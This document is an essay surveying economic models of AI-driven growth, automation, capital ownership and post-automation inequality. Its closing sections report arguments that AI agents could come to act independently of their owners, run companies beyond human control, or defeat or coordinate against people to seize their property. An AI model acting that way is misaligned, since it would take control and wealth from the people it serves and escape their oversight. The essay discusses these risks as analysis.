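The equation Y = B × K applies only if machines can do every task. If people still have to do some of the work, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above one, an abundant input can make up for a scarce one, but if it is below one, the scarce input limits output, as a shortage of drivers limits a haulage firm no matter how many lorries it buys.

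Consider an economy in which all tasks have equal weight. Let x be the output of one half of the tasks and z the output of the other half, both equal to one at the start. If the elasticity is 0.5, total output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/z)

If the first half of the work becomes infinitely productive, the term 0.5/x disappears and output only doubles, to Y = 1/0.5 = 2. The table shows how total output changes at other elasticities.

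| Improvement in half of the tasks | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 1,000 times | 2 times | 32 times | 96 times |
| 1 million times | 2 times | 1,000 times | 42,000 times |
| Infinite | 2 times | infinite | infinite |

The doubling assumes that workers don't move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If they all move, the remaining tasks produce twice as much and total output quadruples. With only a tenth of the tasks left for people, output can rise at most tenfold if workers don't move and a hundredfold if they all do.

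An economy with bottlenecks can therefore still grow very fast for a limited time. An economy that quadrupled in ten years would grow by 15 percent a year. At an elasticity of 0.5, such growth can't continue once automation stops spreading to new tasks.

Aghion and colleagues connect this to Baumol's cost disease. As some things become cheap to produce, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and the sectors that improve slowly make up more of the economy. At an elasticity of 0.5, if half of all tasks become a hundred times cheaper, their share of spending falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. Further improvements in those tasks then add little to growth. This helps explain how two centuries of automation could leave growth rates steady. Jones gives computing as an example. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are nowhere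 near 100 million times as productive.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti looked for the same effect, which they call weak links, in data on important sectors of the American economy. They estimate that the productivity of capital at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automation is beneficial mainly because it moves tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. But weak links make growth accelerate only gradually as more tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario extends Moore's law to the whole economy, and growth reaches only 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

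The blog's author expects at least 30 percent by that year because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Coey makes a related criticism in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He accepts the model as an account of past automation but notes that nothing in it is specific to AI, so optimists have little reason to change their minds. His point about the data is fair, because past machines always left some tasks to people, and their history can't show what would happen if none were left. But an optimist still has to explain how machines will take over the tasks that have resisted automation longest, since those tasks have the most influence in the model's arithmetic.

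Other models predict high growth well before full automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations in which growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, making 30 percent of tasks effortless would about double output, provided the workers moved to other tasks. Output growing 20 percent a year doubles in about four years, so growth could continue at that rate only if automation kept spreading or the economy kept adding capital very quickly.

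### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposed a way to check economic statistics for signs of an approaching singularity. He argued that the main question is how well information technology can substitute for conventional inputs.

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which the workforce is constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more effective every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. At this elasticity, improving capital can make up for the fixed workforce. Capital earns a growing share of income, so the fast-improving part of the economy gets larger and overall growth accelerates, even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

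Nordhaus derived six predictions about economic data from this model. One is that productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches, but he found it slowing down. Another is that capital's share of income should rise towards 100 percent. Four of the six predictions failed, with the best estimates pointing in the opposite direction. He concluded that the singularity was not near, which *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online forum post, takes to mean not before 2100. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021 and used data from before the spread of large language models.

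The tests count against the view that ordinary computers had already started an economic singularity, but they are weaker evidence about the future. In the finite-time example, growth takes 50 years to rise from 2 to 4 percent, a change that recessions and measurement errors could hide for a long time. The elasticity may also change, since Nordhaus could measure only how well past technology substituted for people. A program that makes accountants more productive by doing part of their job would replace them if it could do the whole job.

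A positive result would also be ambiguous, because a wave of automation can raise both productivity growth and capital's share of income for a few years even when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. Anyone repeating the tests would need to see the acceleration continue after the wave had passed.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent, short-run model that simulates the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, whose parent company sells the technology in question, published the paper in September. Anton Korinek heads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, and Charles Jones is the same economist who emphasises weak links. The authors write that their views are not necessarily those of the company, and they attach no probabilities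 to their scenarios.

In the model, output comes from many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Labour or capital performs each task, whichever is cheaper. AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. It can either help a worker do a task faster or replace the worker on that task, in which case the wages for the task become income for capital. Displaced workers must look for jobs in other occupations, which takes time and raises unemployment.

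The gain in productivity depends largely on the share of work that AI could affect, how much of that work people do with it, and how much it improves each task. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 50 percent of work by 2030, people use it for 60 percent of that, and it more than doubles productivity wherever they use it. Under these assumptions, productivity across the whole economy in the model is about 13 percent higher than it would be without AI.

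| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | none | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

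GDP rises by much more than 13 percent in the extreme scenario because automated work needs machines, and the capital stock grows to 56 percent above its path without AI. Productivity growth accounts for slightly less than half of the 15.4 percent growth rate, and capital growth for the rest. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, so nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

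Korinek and colleagues state that their model cannot produce a singularity. In the extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. New ideas also do not improve AI in the model, because the authors set AI progress in advance for each scenario. They therefore regard the small effect of research as a probable lower bound.

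Growth of 15 percent would thus be temporary. AI in this model never does physical work, and the remaining tasks limit output at an elasticity of 0.5, so growth would have to slow once AI had spread through the cognitive occupations. The projection stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out advances in robotics, which could start another wave of growth.

### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

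In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) answer "Probably not". They are responding to people in the AI industry such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has said AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 percent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to prepare for an economy that doubles in the 2030s, apparently within a single year. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is 4 or 5 percent, roughly US growth in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

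They believe that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they argue that capabilities raise GDP only through economic forces that are sometimes counterintuitive. *Explosive growth from AI automation* presents the opposing view that growth models often predict explosive growth by default once AI can replace labour in most or all tasks. Both views can be right because replacing labour in most tasks is such a demanding condition. A system that proves theorems and writes software doesn't meet it if it can't also build houses and look after patients.

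Moll and Imas also expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase they adapt from Milton Friedman's description of monetary policy. The Anthropic model's starting point gives their argument some weight. According to its estimates, AI could affect 14 percent of work in mid-2026, but people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. In the extreme scenario, that share must reach 30 percent by the start of 2030, a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. Korinek agrees that adoption matters, saying in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) that AI would have no economic impact if nobody used it.

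Korinek and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that people have taken up AI systems faster than the scenario assumes, although earlier technologies spread much more slowly. Moll and Imas's forecast would still be wrong if the whole transition simply started five years later, because growth would pass 10 percent within the period it covers. Lags make a large difference only if they spread the change out. If the 32 percent gain in the extreme scenario arrived over 15 years, it would add slightly less than 2 points a year to growth, and the economy would grow at about 4 percent. The two sides could therefore agree on how much AI eventually adds to output and still disagree about whether growth will reach double digits.

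Another reason for doubt is how quickly the economy can add capital. The Anthropic model's schedule for the supply of capital comes from Moll's own 2022 paper with two colleagues, in which the economy needs decades to adjust fully. Korinek and colleagues halve the response but concede that it is still stronger than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They justify this by arguing that automated cognitive work mostly needs computing equipment, which firms can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. That is plausible for data centres, but harder to believe of the offices, transport and power supply that an economy growing by 15 percent would also need.

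Countries at the technological frontier have rarely grown this fast. The United States did so in the early 1940s while mobilising for war. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth, Besiroglu pointed out that poorer countries have often had double-digit growth while catching up. These cases show that a society can build and reorganise at such a pace. But those countries could import existing machines and methods, whereas AI would have to supply new ones just as quickly.

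Moll and Imas add that even Anthropic's own model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. This is true, but it is weak evidence of how likely such growth is, because the model's three scenarios were chosen to illustrate a range. The model also leaves out factors that could make growth faster, such as robots and AI-driven research, and others that could make it slower, such as financial crises, political resistance or a fall in spending by unemployed workers.

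Models with bottlenecks can also produce 10 percent growth. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040, just inside the period that Moll and Imas consider. It requires the whole economy to improve as chips have, which makes "extremely unlikely" easier to defend for a sustained rate than for a single year. If the extreme scenario came true up to 2030 and growth then fell to 4.5 percent, growth would peak at 15 percent but average less than 6 percent a year from 2024 to 2036.

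Moll and Imas make no claim about the economy of 2080 or 2100, so someone who expects an economic singularity later in the century can accept their forecast. The disagreement about the near term may be easier to settle. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek said that the next year or two would show how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity were rising. Settling the disagreement with GDP data will take longer, because almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027 and other economic shocks could hide any early differences.

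## Which parts of the argument depend on capital

The growth models in the previous section treat capital as a quantity, K. They give the same results whoever owns it, provided that the owners save the same share of output. Many accounts of a singularity also assume that investors fund the machines, rival companies race to improve them, and shareholders own whatever results. In these accounts, capital supplies the machinery, gives people a reason to build, and determines who owns the outcome. An argument may depend on one of these roles without depending on the others.

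### Machinery

Capital is an input in every version of the argument. Even an AI system that rewrites its own software runs on chips, which need buildings, cooling and electricity. A software explosion needs the least new machinery, and a full-stack explosion needs the most.

None of this depends on ownership, because a chip does the same calculations for a ministry as for a company. Kurzweil describes the final loop as machines that have access to their own design and improve it in ever faster cycles. Like Good's argument and Chalmers's numbered premises, his description includes no condition about who owns the machines. But because different owners build chips for different reasons, ownership can affect how many chips they build.

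### The reason for building

Chalmers argued that a lack of money or will could prevent an intelligence explosion. His argument therefore depends on people who can pay for the next system and want to build it. The hope of profit can provide both the money and the will, but fear of a military rival can too.

Kurzweil relies on markets more heavily. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes two feedback loops. In one, the methods that people develop at each stage help them create the next. In the other, people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate itself. He called the competitive marketplace the force driving technology forward. Mises Wire's *Exponential Growth or State-Powered Stagnation* quotes his remark that people would have to "repeal capitalism" to stop the progression, and TCS Daily (2005) quotes him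 calling the law of accelerating returns "fundamentally an economic theory".

Yet the same essay traces the acceleration back to the first living cells, billions of years before there were markets. It also lists five generations of computing machines, including three examples that served governments: the tabulators of the 1890 American census, a wartime codebreaking machine and the computers behind the first space launches. The investment loop needs a sponsor who spends more as the technology improves, and an army can be that sponsor. Kurzweil later added that internet use grew smoothly through the dot-com boom and crash, which distorted only share prices. If he is right, the trend can survive large swings in investor confidence. This doesn't show that it could survive without investors, because companies went on building networks after the crash.

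In 2026 private companies pay for most of the machinery that AI runs on. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars, largely on data centres and chips, because they expect to sell what these produce. This spending explains much of the rapid growth in the world's AI computing power. If investors lost confidence, that growth would slow unless someone else paid for it.

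Governments have paid costs of this kind before. The United States spent about 2 billion dollars on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the government owned the plants. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. At the height of the Apollo programme, NASA received just over 4 percent of the federal budget. The same share today would be roughly 300 billion dollars a year.

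Both projects bought most of what they needed from private firms, so they are evidence only that the sponsor need not seek profit. The Soviet Union built a bomb and a satellite without private industry, though it did much worse in computing. Soviet engineers designed their own machines in the 1950s, but in the late 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's System/360 range, and Soviet computers remained years behind. The state did well when it had one clear target and poorly when progress depended on thousands of small improvements for many kinds of user. AI development looks more like computing than like the bomb, so competition between firms may well make it faster.

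### The same laboratory under three sponsors

Suppose a company, a state programme and a public international laboratory each start with the same researchers, chips and AI systems. The laboratory resembles CERN, the particle physics centre that European governments fund jointly. In each round of the loop, the AI systems suggest improvements, the researchers test them and train a new model, the new model joins the research, and the sponsor buys more chips.

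Some of these steps take the same time whoever sponsors them. The same training run on the same chips takes as long for a ministry as for a company. New ideas are equally hard to find, so r, which measures the returns to software research, is the same. A chip factory takes years to build either way, though a government might be able to shorten the wait for permits.

Other steps depend on the sponsor:

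- **Use of the chips.** The company has to run its models for paying customers, which leaves fewer chips for research. The state programme could use all its chips for research, or give many of them to the army.
- **Choice of improvements.** The company favours what customers will buy. At present they buy a great deal of programming help, which is also what the loop needs, but demand could move elsewhere.
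- **Sharing of results.** The company and the state programme have reasons to keep their methods secret. The international laboratory would probably publish, as CERN did when it put the software of the World Wide Web in the public domain in 1993. Outside groups could then build on its work.
- **Approval.** A new model might have to wait for a product launch, a security review or the consent of twenty governments. If training takes three months and approval takes another three, the step takes twice as long, however clever the model is.
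- **More chips.** The company can borrow against expected profits. The public sponsors depend on votes and negotiations, which can go against them. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a giant particle accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, after the government had spent about 2 billion dollars on it.

Extending the earlier example with fixed chips suggests how much the use and supply of chips matter. Suppose research speed is also proportional to the number of chips in use. The table shows how many years ten doublings of software capability would take if the first doubling would take a year with all the original chips.

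| r | All chips on research, none added | Half the chips on research, stock doubles every two years | All chips on research, stock doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 1.2 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 24.6 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

The first column of years represents a public programme with no budget for new chips, and the next represents a company that serves customers and reinvests its revenue. If r is 2, the two finish at almost the same time, because the loop hardly needs new machinery. If r is 0.8, the public programme takes 16 years longer than the company. A government that bought chips as quickly as the company and used them all for research would finish first at every value of r. The company's advantage therefore comes from its growing stock of chips, and the profit motive matters only to the extent that it keeps that stock growing.

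The numbers are only illustrative. Customers also help research by finding faults and supplying data, and approval delays would slow some sponsors more than others. But a weaker loop depends more on continued funding. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. If they are right, it matters a great deal at present whether private investors keep spending.

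### Who owns the result

The argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on who owns the machines afterwards. Critics on the left accept this, but object that many writers assume private ownership will continue without arguing for it. James Steinhoff and Atle Mikkola Kjøsen made this objection in the Marxist journal New Proposals (2021). They argue that people confuse improving human life through technology with accumulating capital. Their example is Kurzweil, who expects the singularity to transform even death but, they say, still expects a need for "business models".

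The example is based on a misreading of its source. In the cited sentence, Kurzweil lists business models, along with death, among the concepts that the singularity will transform. He doesn't predict that they will survive. The start of his 2001 essay is better evidence for the charge. There he promises readers 40 trillion dollars for reading and understanding the essay, and insists that he is serious. The money would come from higher share prices once investors grasped how fast the economy was going to grow. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so the promise makes sense only if private companies and their shareholders still exist to collect those profits.

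Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, suggests how such an assumption can go unnoticed. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to enhance human beings, often expect changes so radical that present social conditions seem irrelevant. They therefore leave those conditions out of their analysis and assume, without discussing it, that present forms of ownership will continue. Thomas also describes a left-leaning wing of the movement that pays more attention to society as a whole, so this isn't true of every transhumanist. Critics can make the same assumption. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, doubts that technology companies would share their privileges with everyone after a singularity, which assumes that the companies would still have those privileges.

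Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, defines the singularity as the complete merger of human consciousness with machines, and argues that pursuing it helps establish the business corporation as the highest authority over social life. Technology companies already control networks that people need for work and politics. Their leaders can spend the money from these networks on ventures outside the reach of any state, such as artificial islands and privately owned cities. If those leaders could also merge with machines, they would never have to hand their power to a new generation. Davis considers this possible but not probable.

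Whether software can improve itself does not depend on a billionaire's wish to live for ever, even if Davis is right about the leaders' motives. He partly allows for this, since he criticises the story that companies and futurists tell rather than AI development itself. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense could also happen without anyone merging with a machine. Davis's own account gives a reason to doubt that corporations could break free of states. Following the legal theorist Joshua Barkan, he holds that the two depend on each other. A company that operated outside every state would lose the courts that enforce its contracts and patents, and would have to defend its property itself.

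Some of Davis's technical claims are out of date. He wrote that AI systems could not yet work without human intervention, whereas OpenAI's agents now finish many research tasks on their own. But his worry about unaccountable companies becomes more serious as the technology improves.

In *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, Vaccari (2020) argues that the idea of the singularity makes free markets look like part of nature. Kurzweil presents technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so if markets drive technology, regulating them seems like interfering with evolution. Vaccari traces this way of thinking to the Physiocrats (eighteenth-century French economists) and to Adam Smith's invisible hand. A modern example is a book by Michael Rothschild, who wrote that capitalism "just happened" and flourishes wherever nobody suppresses it.

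This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil's politics, but his law gives markets less support than Vaccari suggests. The law also covers bacteria, so it can't depend on markets. If all evolution accelerates, there may be other ways to produce acceleration. Kurzweil's remark about repealing capitalism also implies that people could repeal it, which they couldn't do to a law of nature. Two of the philosophers Vaccari discusses also separate technology from the market. Gilbert Simondon thought that commercial pressure slows technical development by adding superfluous features, and Jacques Ellul expected technology to eventually crush capitalism.

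Vaccari's argument that the singularity is becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy is harder to answer. He says the story keeps people optimistic and investing when markets fall. If belief in the trend helps to fund it, its past regularity is weaker evidence about the future, because the money could disappear along with the belief.

The idea has also appealed to people with very different politics. Steinhoff and Kjøsen note that early twentieth-century socialists, including the philosopher Alexander Bogdanov and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, held transhumanist ideas long before people in Silicon Valley did. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, reads the singularity as a projection of late capitalism, but notes that it also resembles classical Marxism, in which history leads to a utopia. The same technology can therefore appear in stories where private property survives and in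 stories where it ends.

If AI changes the economy gradually, it is reasonable to presume without special argument that private ownership will continue. Property law survived electrification and computing, and laws usually stay in force until somebody changes them. The presumption is much weaker for anyone who predicts, as Kurzweil does, that the singularity will transform every institution, because property is an institution.

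### Nick Land's opposite thesis

The British philosopher Nick Land denies that capital and machine intelligence are separate. In the same issue of New Proposals, Sam Popowich cites a summary of Land's view by Steinhoff, Kjøsen and Nick Dyer-Witheford, in which capital and AI come to embody each other, and this frees capital from people instead of freeing people from capitalism. Vaccari calls Land's view the anti-humanist version of Kurzweil's reassuring story. If Land is right, the three roles of capital can't be separated, because the accumulation of capital and the growth of machine intelligence are one process.

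The idea is somewhat plausible because a company that reinvests its profits in better machines tends to outgrow one that doesn't, and competition drives slower-growing companies out of business, whether or not anyone intends this. If machines also become better at trading, design and management, competition will push companies to let them do that work. Thomas observes that financial systems are already largely machine-based. Eventually, a company might have no human staff, and its machines might reinvest all the profits without a human owner deciding to do so.

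Land's claim that capital and AI are one process is much stronger than the claim that capital speeds up AI, and the spending of 2026 fits both. Land's claim would be less plausible if a feedback loop kept accelerating in a public laboratory with no profits or competitors, or if governments or owners held back profitable systems for many years without losing out to rivals. It would also be less plausible if a highly capable machine used its power to end profit, for example by giving away everything it produced.

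History provides some evidence against Land's thesis. Capital accumulated for centuries without any machine intelligence. Engineers at the British Post Office, then a government department, built the codebreaking computer Colossus during the Second World War, and the US Army paid for ENIAC, an early general-purpose computer. Land's defenders could answer that the process was still at an early stage, and that states at war compete and accumulate much as companies do. But if every organisation that competes and grows counts as capital, the word no longer refers to private ownership for profit, and it becomes hard to imagine any evidence against the thesis.

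It is easier to defend the more modest claim that competition pushes people to hand decisions over to machines. The competition can be between armies as well as companies, so the company and the state programme in the thought experiment would both face that pressure. An international laboratory would face much less of it if every country capable of building such systems had joined, because it would then have no rival.

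## If private ownership continues after full automation

If property law survived full automation unchanged, nearly all income would go to the owners of machines, because production would no longer need human labour. Even in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, labour still receives 45 percent of income in 2030. Economists and bloggers disagree about how unequal a fully automated economy would become, and some doubt that human owners would keep control of it.

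### Wages and the cost of a machine

An employer has no reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, loses 15 percent of its value each year, and needs $5,000 a year for electricity and repairs. If investors expect a 5 percent return, it has to earn $25,000 a year. A robot that works 5,000 hours a year then costs $5 an hour, and competition pushes the wage for its job towards that figure. If the robot's price and running costs fall by 90 percent, the wage falls to 50 cents, which might not pay for a worker's food. While machines are scarce, though, wages could stay higher. If investors in a booming economy expected a 50 percent return, the original robot would cost $14 an hour.

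This ceiling applies only to work that machines can do. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that if people remain a bottleneck for some goods and services, demand for their labour will soar and their share of income could rise. Full automation in their sense requires only that everything people produce has a machine-made alternative close enough that buyers don't shift most of their spending to the human version, so some singers and footballers could still be human.

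Labour's share of income can collapse while wages rise. If capital initially receives 40 percent of income and capital per worker grows a hundredfold, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. With an elasticity of 2, output rises 21-fold and wages 4.6-fold, but labour's share falls from 60 to 13 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, machines become so plentiful relative to workers that capital's share falls below 1 percent. The past looks more like the second case. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

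### Two families

Once wages are negligible, a family's wealth depends on what it owned at the start, the return it earns and the share of its income it saves. Suppose one family has 10 million dollars and another has 100,000. If both earn a 20 percent return each year and save half of it, both fortunes grow by 10 percent a year. After 30 years each family is 17 times as rich, and the richer family still has 100 times as much as the other. The table shows what happens if the richer family earns or saves more.

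| Richer family's advantage | Its wealth after 30 years | Poorer family's wealth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $174 million | $1.7 million | 100 to 1 |
| Earns 25% instead of 20% | $342 million | $1.7 million | 196 to 1 |
| Saves 80% instead of 50% | $858 million | $1.7 million | 492 to 1 |
| Both | $2.4 billion | $1.7 million | 1,360 to 1 |

In every row, the poorer family's wealth grows at the same rate as the richer family's, but the poorer family has lost its main way of catching up, which is saving from wages. Today, saving $20,000 a year would add 20 percent to its wealth in the first year, while the same amount would add only 0.2 percent to the richer family's. A family that starts with nothing stays at zero whatever the rate of return, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

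### Would positions become permanent?

L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argued that full automation could fix people's relative positions for good. The essay, which also appeared as *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, has five premises:

1. AI does nearly all paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people.
2. Money can therefore buy outstanding work directly.
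3. Most people lose their power over companies and states, because that power came from their labour.
4. Nobody can rise from modest beginnings through talent and effort.
5. No political movement redistributes wealth on a large scale.

It follows that those who own a lot of capital when the change comes have a permanent advantage.

The second premise describes a real change. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX began and funded it better for most of its history, yet SpaceX far outperformed it. Bezos could not simply buy a team as good as SpaceX's. With AI, anyone who can pay for the chips can run copies of the best engineer. The same change supports the fourth premise, since an investment fund could start hundreds of companies without human founders.

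L Rudolf L later stressed that the third premise mattered more than inequality between people. To compete with one another, modern states have needed educated workers and prosperous consumers, and a strike or a mutiny could stop a government. If machines run the economy and the army, a state's power no longer depends on how it treats its people. The essay's best case is a richer, more unequal and static Norway, with AI in place of oil. People would live well, but only because institutions remained benevolent.

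The fifth premise is less secure. It relies on Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, which attributes the great reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and plague. But none of the societies where these occurred had an electorate that lived without wages. L Rudolf L acknowledges that people without jobs might spend their time on politics and build a new movement.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* on Astral Codex Ten. His summary adds a step the original essay does not spell out: everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone will earn the same return. He then gives eight reasons for doubt. Some describe a different future, in which AI kills everyone or makes property meaningless. Others describe developments that would make inequality matter less. For example, goods might become so plentiful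 that the rich could outbid others only for antiques and land on Earth.

Alexander finds government intervention "pretty likely". Voters who reject a wealth tax while the economy needs capitalists might accept one once billionaires are immortal and idle. Intervention would require voters to keep control of the government, and the third premise is a reason to fear that they won't.

In one of his examples, investments grow a thousandfold in a year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. A person who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spends everything has only the next payment. Equal returns therefore preserve relative wealth only if people also save in equal proportion. Wide gaps could open between people who started out with the same wealth, and between early investors and people born centuries later.

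### Trammell and Patel's spiral

Trammell and Patel expect wealth gaps to widen. In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth concentrates over time because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when extra capital lowered returns and raised wages, but that full automation would remove this limit on inequality.

Trammell and Patel suggest that inequality would settle at a stable level if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same share of income and earned the same return. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person receives everything, would then be about 0.95. It is now 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect saving rates and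 returns to differ between people, which would push the coefficient above 0.95.

Returns could differ between large and small investors because the fastest-growing companies often sell shares only to large ones. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 percent since 2000. Real estate also makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated supply chain. The richest 1 percent own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, and the bottom half own 1 percent. Poor countries would face a similar problem, because they have caught up by putting cheap labour to better use, which would no longer work after full automation. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI might narrow the gap in returns by making it easier to pool small savings.

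In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share may rise a long way but doubts that labour's will reach zero. In his model, it could do so if machines were perfect substitutes for people or if capital grew without limit. Albrecht says that perfect substitution would make labour worthless however much capital existed, but that is an overstatement. A worker who is as good as a robot is still worth what the robot costs, so labour's share approaches zero only as the number of robots grows.

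Capital grows without limit only if each new machine always earns enough to cover depreciation and compensate savers for waiting. Albrecht suggests 30 percent a year for the depreciation of AI hardware and 3 percent for savers, so a dollar's worth of machines must produce at least 33 cents a year. In the earlier equation, Y = B × K, B must exceed 0.33. B is only 0.29 in an economy whose capital is worth 3.5 years of output, but it is 1 if capital is worth one year's output. If returns fall below the threshold, accumulation stops, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 percent.

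But most of that 30 percent is obsolescence rather than wear. Machines become obsolete because newer ones do more for the same money, so the progress that raises the threshold also raises B. Scarce land or energy would be a firmer limit, but it wouldn't help workers much because the owners of the land and energy would collect the income.

Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's remedy, a progressive global tax on capital. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they respond by investing less. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. This objection is sound for the decades in which wages still matter but much weaker afterwards, although the tax would still slow growth, as Trammell and Patel accept.

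Other critics question whether such inequality would do any harm. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, reports that the economist Tom Holden cares about unequal consumption, not unequal wealth. Zvi would happily live in a world where other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth. He concedes that great wealth turns into political power, which is the better reason for concern.

### Whether human owners would keep their property

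Zvi mainly objects that Trammell and Patel assume people will remain the principal owners and the law will protect claims of any size. People could lose that position through theft, or they could keep all their property and still lose it because the rest of the economy grew faster than their holdings.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that the economy would outgrow human owners even if peace and the rule of law lasted. He compares them to the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power but became a minor force within one or two centuries. The new wealth came from factories and railways, not farmland. Landowners couldn't protect themselves by buying shares in everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that financed their expansion out of their own profits. Investors also couldn't tell what a new venture would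 be worth, so the people who ran it kept part of the value.

Millidge expects AI systems to gain in the same way, and small losses for human owners compound. If owners lose 1 percent of their share of the economy in each round of investment, they keep 90 percent of their original share after ten rounds, but only 37 percent after a hundred. If they lose 10 percent each time, they keep 35 percent after ten rounds and about half a percent after fifty. Faster growth shortens the rounds, so these losses accumulate sooner.

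The calculation assumes that wealth flows only from people to machines. If people lost 10 percent of their share in each round but taxes returned 1 percent of the machines' share, the human share would settle at about 9 percent instead of falling to zero. The comparison with the aristocracy also assumes that AI systems can own things. The industrialists were people, and the law let them keep what they earned. If the law forbids AI systems to do the same, the gains go to other people, so particular families lose some of their share but humanity as a whole does not. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build AI agents that act independently of their owners, but he expects some to appear through accident, malice or a gradual loosening of control.

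Millidge argues that people could lose control of companies even if they kept legal ownership. Shareholders already struggle to supervise managers who know the business better than they do. If the managers were AI systems that thought faster than any investor, people might own every company but make none of the decisions. Millidge doesn't expect this to make people poor. He notes that the descendants of aristocrats have modern medicine and probably live better than their ancestors did.

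The strongest case that owners could keep their property rests on law. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth of roughly 1 trillion dollars, since they could change the constitution and would win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would then fear for their own property and stop investing. He argues that AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to respect human claims, even after human labour had become useless. The economist Robin Hanson similarly argued in 2009 that people should care less about whether machines share their values than about whether both live under the same law. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, add that under present law humans and AI systems each do best by disabling the other first. They propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and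 sue for damages.

Assadi names two cases in which this protection fails. A single AI system that could defeat everyone else would have no partners whose trust it could lose. Many systems that coordinated almost perfectly could take people's property and still trust one another. He thinks a gradual transition would prevent both, and gives a software intelligence explosion only a 5 to 10 percent chance. His historical evidence is mixed. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands through British rule and up to 1948, but the United States expelled the Cherokee from land that treaties had guaranteed them. Zvi adds that governments have often seized the property of rich groups that had lost their power.

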